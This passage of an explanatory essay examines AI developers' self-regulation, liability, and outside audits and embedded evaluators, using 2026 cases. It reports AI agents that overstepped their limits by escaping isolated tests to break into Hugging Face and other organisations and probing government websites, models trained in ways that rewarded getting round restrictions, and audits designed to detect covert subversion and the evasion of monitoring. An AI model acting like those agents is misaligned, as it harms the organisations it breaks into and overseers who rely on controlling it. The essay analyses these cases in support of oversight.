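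Williams and Freund report another justification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold triggered very expensive protections or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. That incentive is a good reason to distrust the old policy, and also to let someone other than Anthropic decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

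Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models far more capable than those of early 2026. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, but Anthropic can't yet do the same. Neither situation covers the case people worry about most, a close race in which at least one developer is careless.

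Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, point out that a footnote in the old pledge would have let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors didn't have similar ones. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public and governments in a way that a report admitting to high risk probably won't.

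Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", although it had always been able to revise the policy. Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

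Even on Karnofsky's account, the pledge offered little protection in the circumstances people wanted it for. Anthropic withdrew it while writing that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals pressed on, had "not yet arisen". The company's own board has the power to withdraw such a pledge, in consultation with a trust that Anthropic set up. Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy between April and July.

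Anthropic itself writes in the same policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide safety recommendations is probably to have third parties govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund reply that, if so, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation.

### Other voluntary promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these down into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

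The details fit the argument about what outsiders can see. Every company reported what its models could do, which helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

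But a zero in this study means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise, and companies have good reasons to say little about their security. Some of the sixteen hardly develop models at all. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many got full marks because they didn't make models that generate them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the biggest developers' industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies.

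The commitments included no way to check whether companies kept them. More than a year after most of the companies signed, careful researchers with a list of 480 items to look up often could not tell whether the companies had done what they promised. That may matter more than the scores to anyone deciding whether to rely on voluntary promises.

A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine developers and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded each company on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are opinions, and the panel was hardly neutral, since one member, Stuart Russell, endorsed the 2024 letter.

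The panel's factual findings are more useful than its grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain limits. All four had also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. The index also provides evidence on the letter's premise about internal governance. OpenAI's leadership could override its safety advisory group, and at Google DeepMind it was unclear which internal body, if any, could stop a deployment against the executives' wishes.

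### The break-ins of 2026

The index's cutoff was a few weeks before the most serious incidents so far. In July OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation on cybersecurity tests, broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then found that its models had broken into three organisations during similar tests. The dates show how long each developer took to discover the break-ins and then to tell anyone.

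| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | From 11 July | Between April and July |
| Developer identified them | 20 July | 24 July |
| Developer told the victims | 21 July | 27 July |
| Developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the dates for OpenAI. The company disclosed the link between its agents and the attack a day after finding it, but finding it had taken much longer. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it didn't understand the significance of what colleagues had seen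 in May.

So OpenAI's leaders lacked information that other people in the company had. This slightly complicates the argument for oversight, because an outside overseer who relied on what management knew would have found out no sooner. The overseer would have needed to see the warnings directly or to have insisted beforehand on a better system for handling them.

The investigation also shows how much only a developer can discover. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions, which may have made the behaviour more likely. Finding this required access to the training records, and nobody could have learned it by using the finished model.

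OpenAI deserves only limited credit for coming forward. Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An investigation was likely, so staying silent would have been dangerous for OpenAI. Its disclosure is therefore little evidence of what it would do if no one else had noticed.

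Anthropic's case is better evidence for self-regulation. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that the company went through 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to break-ins. It could probably have kept quiet about them. But Freedman and Hadfield write that nobody detected the incidents when they happened. Some of the break-ins had gone unnoticed for months, and Anthropic went looking only after a competitor's public embarrassment.

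Meta disclosed a similar incident soon afterwards. The public cannot tell from these disclosures whether developers reliably report incidents, because it has no list of all incidents to compare them with. If another developer had found a break-in and concealed it, the public record would look the same. The disclosures also do not show how common such incidents are. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

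### Voluntary pauses and the "race to the top"

The developers also took steps that cost them money. OpenAI delayed its largest training runs after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic temporarily halted some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites, the Associated Press reported. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed.

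These decisions are evidence against the crudest version of the externality argument, in which a developer always takes the money. They also fit poorly with Anthropic's argument from February that a company that pauses alone loses the race, since two leading developers stopped work within months of each other. A leading developer can apparently slow down for some weeks and survive, though that doesn't show it could do so for a year.

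However, the pauses came when the developers themselves had more to lose. The attack was front-page news, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. In the release example, this is like raising the developer's share of the harm above $100 billion. Outsiders can't tell how much of the restraint came from conscience and how much from pressure. Either way, the pauses followed incidents the public knew about, and the company alone decided when the danger had passed.

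Amodei offers a more ambitious defence, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he describes how it works in recruitment. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a candidate chooses Anthropic partly because of it. Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice, "almost without fail". He sometimes sees similar effects among customers and in the media. He accepts that commercial competition can also drive a race to the bottom, but thinks the Race to the Top is a powerful way to counteract it.

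This is a chief executive's testimony about his own company, and he gives no figures, but it has some independent support. Williams and Freund note that eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Without them, legislators would have had much less to draw on.

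But recruitment should spread practices much better when job candidates can see them. A candidate can read a company's published safety framework, but she has no way to know whether its on-call staff would stop an evaluation when an alert came in at the weekend. The failures of 2026 were mostly in practices that candidates can't see.

Bad practice can spread the same way. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change of policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A good example may also do little to improve the least careful companies. Almost three years after Anthropic's first framework, the Future of Life Institute's panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If the least careful developers set the pace, as Anthropic argued in February, improving the others isn't enough.

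Amodei admits a further difficulty with the race to the top. It works best when Anthropic leads, because Anthropic then has more influence over the other companies, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. A developer that follows this strategy must keep its models at the frontier, which gives it a respectable reason to do what its investors would want anyway.

### Could liability supply the missing incentive?

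If the problem is that developers don't pay for the harm they cause, an obvious remedy is strict liability. A developer would owe compensation for any harm its models caused, whether or not it had been careless. The big advantage over detailed regulation is that no official has to decide how safe a model should be. Instead, the developer, which knows most about the model, weighs the expected damages against the gains from release.

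Liability could work well for harms of moderate size. If a model did $20 billion of damage and a court made the developer pay all of it, a company worth $100 billion would have a strong reason to take the risk seriously. The break-ins of 2026 were small by this standard, and the victims could at least try to put a price on the damage.

The victims also have to know whom to sue. Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins because Anthropic told them. If victims can trace only half of such harms to the developer, it can expect to pay for only half of them. Worse, a developer that must pay for every incident it reports has a reason to stop looking for incidents. A duty to report, with a heavy penalty for concealment, would reduce this problem, but somebody outside the company would have to enforce it.

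Liability does very little to deter a developer from risking a catastrophe, and after extinction there would be no court to impose it. In the release example, the developer already loses everything it has, which is $100 billion. A court order to pay the full $1,000 billion would not increase that loss, so it would not change the developer's decision.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way round this in 2024. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a huge one, the court would add punitive damages for the huge harm that the developer had risked. In principle, this makes the developer pay for catastrophic risks while it still has the money. But the damages needed may be larger than a court can award. In the release example, an early release imposes $9 billion of expected harm on people other than the developer. Suppose that it also has a 10% chance of causing a small,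 provable harm of $50 million. To make the developer bear the $9 billion, the court would have to award an extra $90 billion each time the small harm occurred, or 1,800 times the actual damage. The United States Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, which would usually limit them in this case to less than $500 million.

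Legislators could instead require developers to buy insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster would want to inspect the developer and charge careless companies more, so caution would save money long before any disaster. No insurer could cover a loss of $1 trillion, although a government might guarantee the largest claims. Freedman and Hadfield also point out that insurers have no trusted, independent evidence about catastrophic risks from AI. To set their prices, insurers would have to rely on the developer's own account of its safety or find someone outside the company to check it.

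## How would outside oversight work, and can the overseers be independent?

To find out how careful a developer is, an insurer, customer or government needs help from someone who can see the evidence and has no stake in the answer. Such a person or body is usually called an evaluator. Some evaluators test models, and others examine how a developer handles safety. An audit is an outside body's check of a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard.

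### One audit, from claim to consequence

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them was Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and check four claims about "subversion", meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

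1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model were reasoning about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Each of these claims could fail an audit, whereas one as vague as "our models are safe" hardly could. The claim about training may well fail for some models, because OpenAI has admitted that its training sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions.

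Next, OpenAI will give Apollo access to selected models, both public and unreleased, and to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Apollo will also get relevant training data, records of how staff intervened in training, and access to the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and it will talk with researchers who can explain all this.

To test the claim about training, an evaluator could sample training episodes in which the model earned a high reward and look for any in which it did so by getting round a restriction. She could then give the same tasks to checkpoints from before and after those episodes to see whether the behaviour had become more common. Both steps require access to more than the finished model. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, and that outside assessment of training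 runs should become standard.

The claim about internal use is harder to test because it is a claim that something never happened. In July, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs. An evaluator who read 3,000 of those runs chosen at random, about 2% of the total, would have had an 88% chance of missing all six. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would have had to read about 55,000. In practice, evaluators need software that searches all the records. If the software belongs to the developer, the evaluators have to test it too.

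Apollo will then publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other claims, covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI says that the most useful evaluation reports specify what claim a test was designed to check. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

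If Apollo finds that one of the claims is false, OpenAI might retrain the model or improve its monitoring, and critics and customers could press it to do so. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Apollo cannot make OpenAI change a model or hold back a release. Audits have more force when someone else acts on the result. A company that cannot get its accounts audited can lose its stock-market listing, and an aviation authority can ground an aircraft that fails an inspection.

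### What can an auditor conclude?

An audit's reliability depends on what the auditors saw and how much they had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. The conclusions in the table paraphrase their examples.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks; tests through an interface, a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
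| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal safety documents, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
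| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records, checks on hardware | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-2 the auditors repeat tests and read logs, but they still assume that the company is not deceiving them. Their report is therefore good evidence that the company was not careless, but poor evidence that it did not commit fraud.

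To find a secret training run, auditors would have to account for the company's computing power. If its chips can do 100 units of work in a month, and its disclosed training runs and services add up to 80, the auditors would want to know what happened to the other 20. Brundage and colleagues say that this accounting is technically difficult, and that at lower levels auditors will probably have to accept the company's figures.

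In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and up to several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Apollo's project at OpenAI has roughly the length and access of an AAL-2 audit but covers only one kind of risk.

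Even at the highest level, a dangerous company could pass its audit if the whole industry's methods shared an unknown weakness.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models, because a correct finding about one part can be misleading about the rest. For example, auditors using the public service might find that a model refuses all requests for help with weapons. That finding offers little reassurance if the company stores the model's weights so carelessly that someone could steal them.

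Before the Hugging Face break-in, no test of the model could have shown how OpenAI's on-call staff would respond to an alert. An auditor who read the company's incident procedures and interviewed those staff might have foreseen the problem.

Audits also go out of date. A company can change a model or its safeguards within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. They would review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, while a new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would monitor the model's everyday behaviour continuously. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst about whatever it was withholding, as financial auditors already do.

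### Who chooses the overseer, and what can it compel?

An auditor with full access may still soften its report if it would lose a client over a harsh one. An honest report may also be ignored. The main designs for oversight deal with these problems in different ways.

| Design | Who chooses the overseer? | Who pays? | What can it see? | What can it compel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned testing | The developer | Often the developer | What the contract allows | Nothing |
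| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The developer or the evaluator's own funders | Up to what an employee can see | Nothing, though it may be free to publish |
| Government supervision | The state | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Whatever officials may legally demand | Changes, delays, loss of a licence |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from a list approved by the state | The developer | What it needs for certification | Changes, if the law makes certification compulsory |
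| Opt-in certification | The developer, from a similar list | The developer | What it needs for certification | Nothing, but it can deny the developer legal protection |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, among willing insurers | The developer, through premiums | What it demands before offering cover | Precautions, as a condition of cover |

In commissioned testing, the familiar arrangement, a developer invites an evaluator to test a model, usually before release. Many evaluators are small organisations, and Tech Policy Press warns that they can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Some contracts also bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

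Government supervision gives the overseer far more power. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills, proposes a system modelled on bank supervision. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview staff at every level and ask for more information whenever something worried them. At first, they might simply spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in an extreme case, take away the developer's licence.

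Supervisors can watch several developers for a year and act on what they learn, so they do not need to know in advance which rules would work. This partly answers Amodei's worry that regulators lack the knowledge to make good trade-offs. But the same discretion allows supervisors to be arbitrary, or to hold up useful products out of excessive caution. They may also come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain, a problem known as regulatory capture, especially if those firms can offer them much higher salaries. An agency that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for hackers.

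Given these drawbacks, Wills argues in the abstract of his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, that governments should use supervision only where no other approach could achieve their aims, and that frontier AI is such a case. His argument therefore depends on private alternatives being too weak to achieve those aims.

*Regulatory Markets*, by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes the best-known private alternative. As AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains the idea, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private verifiers, which compete to certify that developers meet those outcomes. The verifiers should understand the technology better than officials do, and competition should keep their methods up to date. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers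 to hire such verifiers.

But competition might also favour lenient verifiers. Suppose one verifier requires three months and full access, while another requires two weeks and a completed questionnaire. If both certificates have the same legal value, a developer in a hurry will pay for the second. The government could withdraw the lenient verifier's licence, but officials would first have to recognise that its checks were poor, and the scheme exists because they lack the expertise to do so.

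There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are hired affects what they report. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied private auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

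A frontier AI regulator could copy all these measures, but they might not work as well. A second team can check a smoke reading by measuring again, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. There may also be too few competent evaluators to assign them at random. Brundage and colleagues favour some of the same remedies. They want a body that audits the auditors, and from AAL-3 upwards they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

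Dean Ball, a policy researcher, prefers an opt-in scheme in which developers that meet a private body's standards gain protection from certain lawsuits. This might attract companies that would fight a compulsory scheme, but it makes lenient certification more dangerous. If a lax body certified a careless developer, the threat of those lawsuits would no longer deter the developer, and the public would get very little in exchange.

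Fathom, a non-profit that turned Ball's idea into model legislation, proposes a compromise in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The paper says verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. It says a competitive market fits the voluntary part more naturally. This is a significant concession from a leading supporter of private verifiers, because catastrophic risks are the main reason for wanting oversight of frontier AI.

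AI Frontiers proposes compulsory insurance to discourage leniency. Unlike a verifier, which still collects its fee if it passes a careless developer, an insurer may have to pay for the damage that developer causes.

Insurers seem reluctant to take on the job. According to an article published by the Institute for Law and AI and written by an employee of a company that sells AI insurance, some major insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers lack the data on past losses they need to set prices. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents and a federal guarantee for the largest losses, like the one that covers nuclear accidents in the United States. The guarantee would make insurance easier to buy, but it would also give insurers less reason to worry about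 the worst outcomes. If the government paid for all losses above $10 billion, for example, an insurer would have little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $20 billion or $1 trillion.

CSIS also wants the government to license verifiers, since insurers need someone to supply them with evidence. The designs can be combined in other ways. For example, a government supervisor could commission private audits and use its legal powers when a developer failed one.

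### Embedded evaluators and their terms

None of the compulsory designs yet governs the leading developers as a group, so most of the recent evidence is about voluntary arrangements. One such arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who has continuing access inside the company, comparable to an employee's. Embedded evaluators became prominent in September 2026, when Amodei promised to bring outsiders into Anthropic and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

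A few days later, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed a letter setting out what they thought such arrangements needed in order to be credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

1. **Independence.** The developer does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it and does not make payment depend on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control.
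2. **Variety.** The developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they can say where they disagree.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators can speak freely to the company's board and can publish their findings and evidence. The developer may remove material only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from vindictive lawsuits and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
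5. **Access.** Evaluators get what the company's own highly privileged staff get for similar work, including candid one-to-one conversations, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree considerably about how dangerous AI is. Many of the others run or work for evaluators and so have a stake in how oversight is set up, although their conditions on business ties would rule out some lucrative work.

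On 18 September, the day the letter came out, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. In Anthropic's announcement of that partnership, Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, looked forward to helping organisations "embed AI everywhere". So Accenture benefits when its clients adopt Claude, and a damaging report on Claude's safety could hurt its business. The independence condition forbids this kind of commercial tie.

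Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the company as saying that it will do so directly because the work is urgent, but that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, and that nobody has yet settled what such evaluators should see or how they should report. The money could do a lot for a field with few trained people. Accenture may do careful technical work, but its business with Anthropic gives outsiders good reason to want a second opinion.

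**METR at Anthropic.** METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California non-profit, is a much stronger choice on paper. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to use its own funds for this work. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, and they are a reason to want several evaluators with different backgrounds.

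The agreement followed hard bargaining. In September Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to have the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work, which would make it harder for staff to speak candidly.

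On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material. In a statement carried by NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR also promised to describe the limits of its access in its report.

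Anthropic does not give every evaluator these terms. Evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers conduct narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom later.

OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo and others are much more limited. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic on the conditions outsiders can check most easily.

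| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Takes no money from AI companies; critics point to personal ties | Recuses staff who have a financial interest in a company it evaluates |
| Openness | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can ask for redactions, even of evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo can explain their effect |
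| Access | Roughly that of risk assessment staff, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, records and researchers for four months |

Apollo Research sets the recusal rule itself in its published norms. Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting the forum's conditions, although the letter's exception for outsiders' data does not cover the architecture of Anthropic's own models. OpenAI is much further from meeting them. thezvi notes that OpenAI's evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. None of the four projects has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

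METR, which is also working with OpenAI, will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Transluce, another non-profit, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and may not tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

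The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work. The project may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little they can use to judge the company.

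thezvi concludes that the evaluators are credible and the work is valuable, but that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of access like an employee's. The evidence supports him so far. OpenAI does describe these projects as a first phase, and it intends to give Transluce a further eight weeks or so in early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Even generous access may not be enough for such small teams. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in the matter, but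 six people will certainly have to leave a lot unexamined.

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money is still not fully independent, because it needs the developer's permission to study its models. METR can survive without Anthropic's money, but it cannot study an unreleased Claude model if Anthropic denies it access. Evaluators who want to be invited back may soften their criticism without being asked. A legal right of access would remove this pressure. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators also need a workable business model.

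### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

The most revealing outside inquiry of 2026 came before any of these agreements, when OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine its internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. Their report showed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Hugging Face could not have established this alone, because it saw only the attack and not the agents' messages to one another.

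METR and Redwood called the inquiry "brief", and OpenAI decided whether to give them access at all. OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters. The researchers said their main findings survived, which is reassuring, but nobody outside can compare the versions, and emphasis matters a good deal when most people will read only the first page. Under terms like those METR later obtained from Anthropic, METR could at least have objected publicly to any redactions.

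### What employees can tell an overseer

Evaluators with access to every record still have to know which ones to read, and employees can often tell them. For example, before the Hugging Face break-in, an evaluator could have learned more from the team that had seen an agent reach the internet in May than from OpenAI's leaders.

Brundage and colleagues therefore include interviews starting at the lowest assurance level and add protected channels for whistleblowers at the highest ones. At AAL-4 they also suggest bounties for employees who disclose unaccounted-for computing power. A training run stays secret only if everyone who works on it keeps quiet, and a large reward would make that less likely.

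Existing whistleblower law fits private evaluators poorly. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR. An employee who tells METR about a danger may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, even though METR's staff are better placed to understand the danger and may be working in the same building.

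The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 show why this matters. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers dismissed, had been METR's main technical contact. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really dismissed because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

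Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, understood OpenAI to be accusing him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies. Jasmine Wang says she once needed access to the executive's email for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders say in a statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, that the company's investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

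Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule more strictly because of who they were talking to. METR knows at least what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment on the dismissals. An independent person with access to OpenAI's investigation could probably settle much of the dispute, and OpenAI could appoint one without publishing secrets.

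The dismissals can discourage other employees whichever side is right. OpenAI has not publicly explained what the three shared or which disclosures it considers acceptable, so a cautious researcher may tell evaluators as little as possible. The three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that their former colleagues had already become afraid to speak freely. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included working with outside evaluators and keeping an open dialogue with them.

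OpenAI's agreement with Apollo five weeks later set a further limit by barring Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable case for this, since employees can be mistaken or pass on rumours. But if an employee describes a decision that left no written record, OpenAI can keep the description out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, which would at least warn readers that something was missing.

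The day before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. An evaluator's contract could also list what employees may tell the evaluator and forbid the company from punishing them for sharing it. An employee in Korbak's position would then know before the first meeting what he was free to say.

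## What would oversight cost in lost or delayed benefits?

Giving six METR employees laptops and desks costs Anthropic very little, but a regulator who kept a useful model off the market for six months could deprive the public of large benefits. Critics of stronger oversight mostly have delays like that in mind.

### The case against stronger oversight

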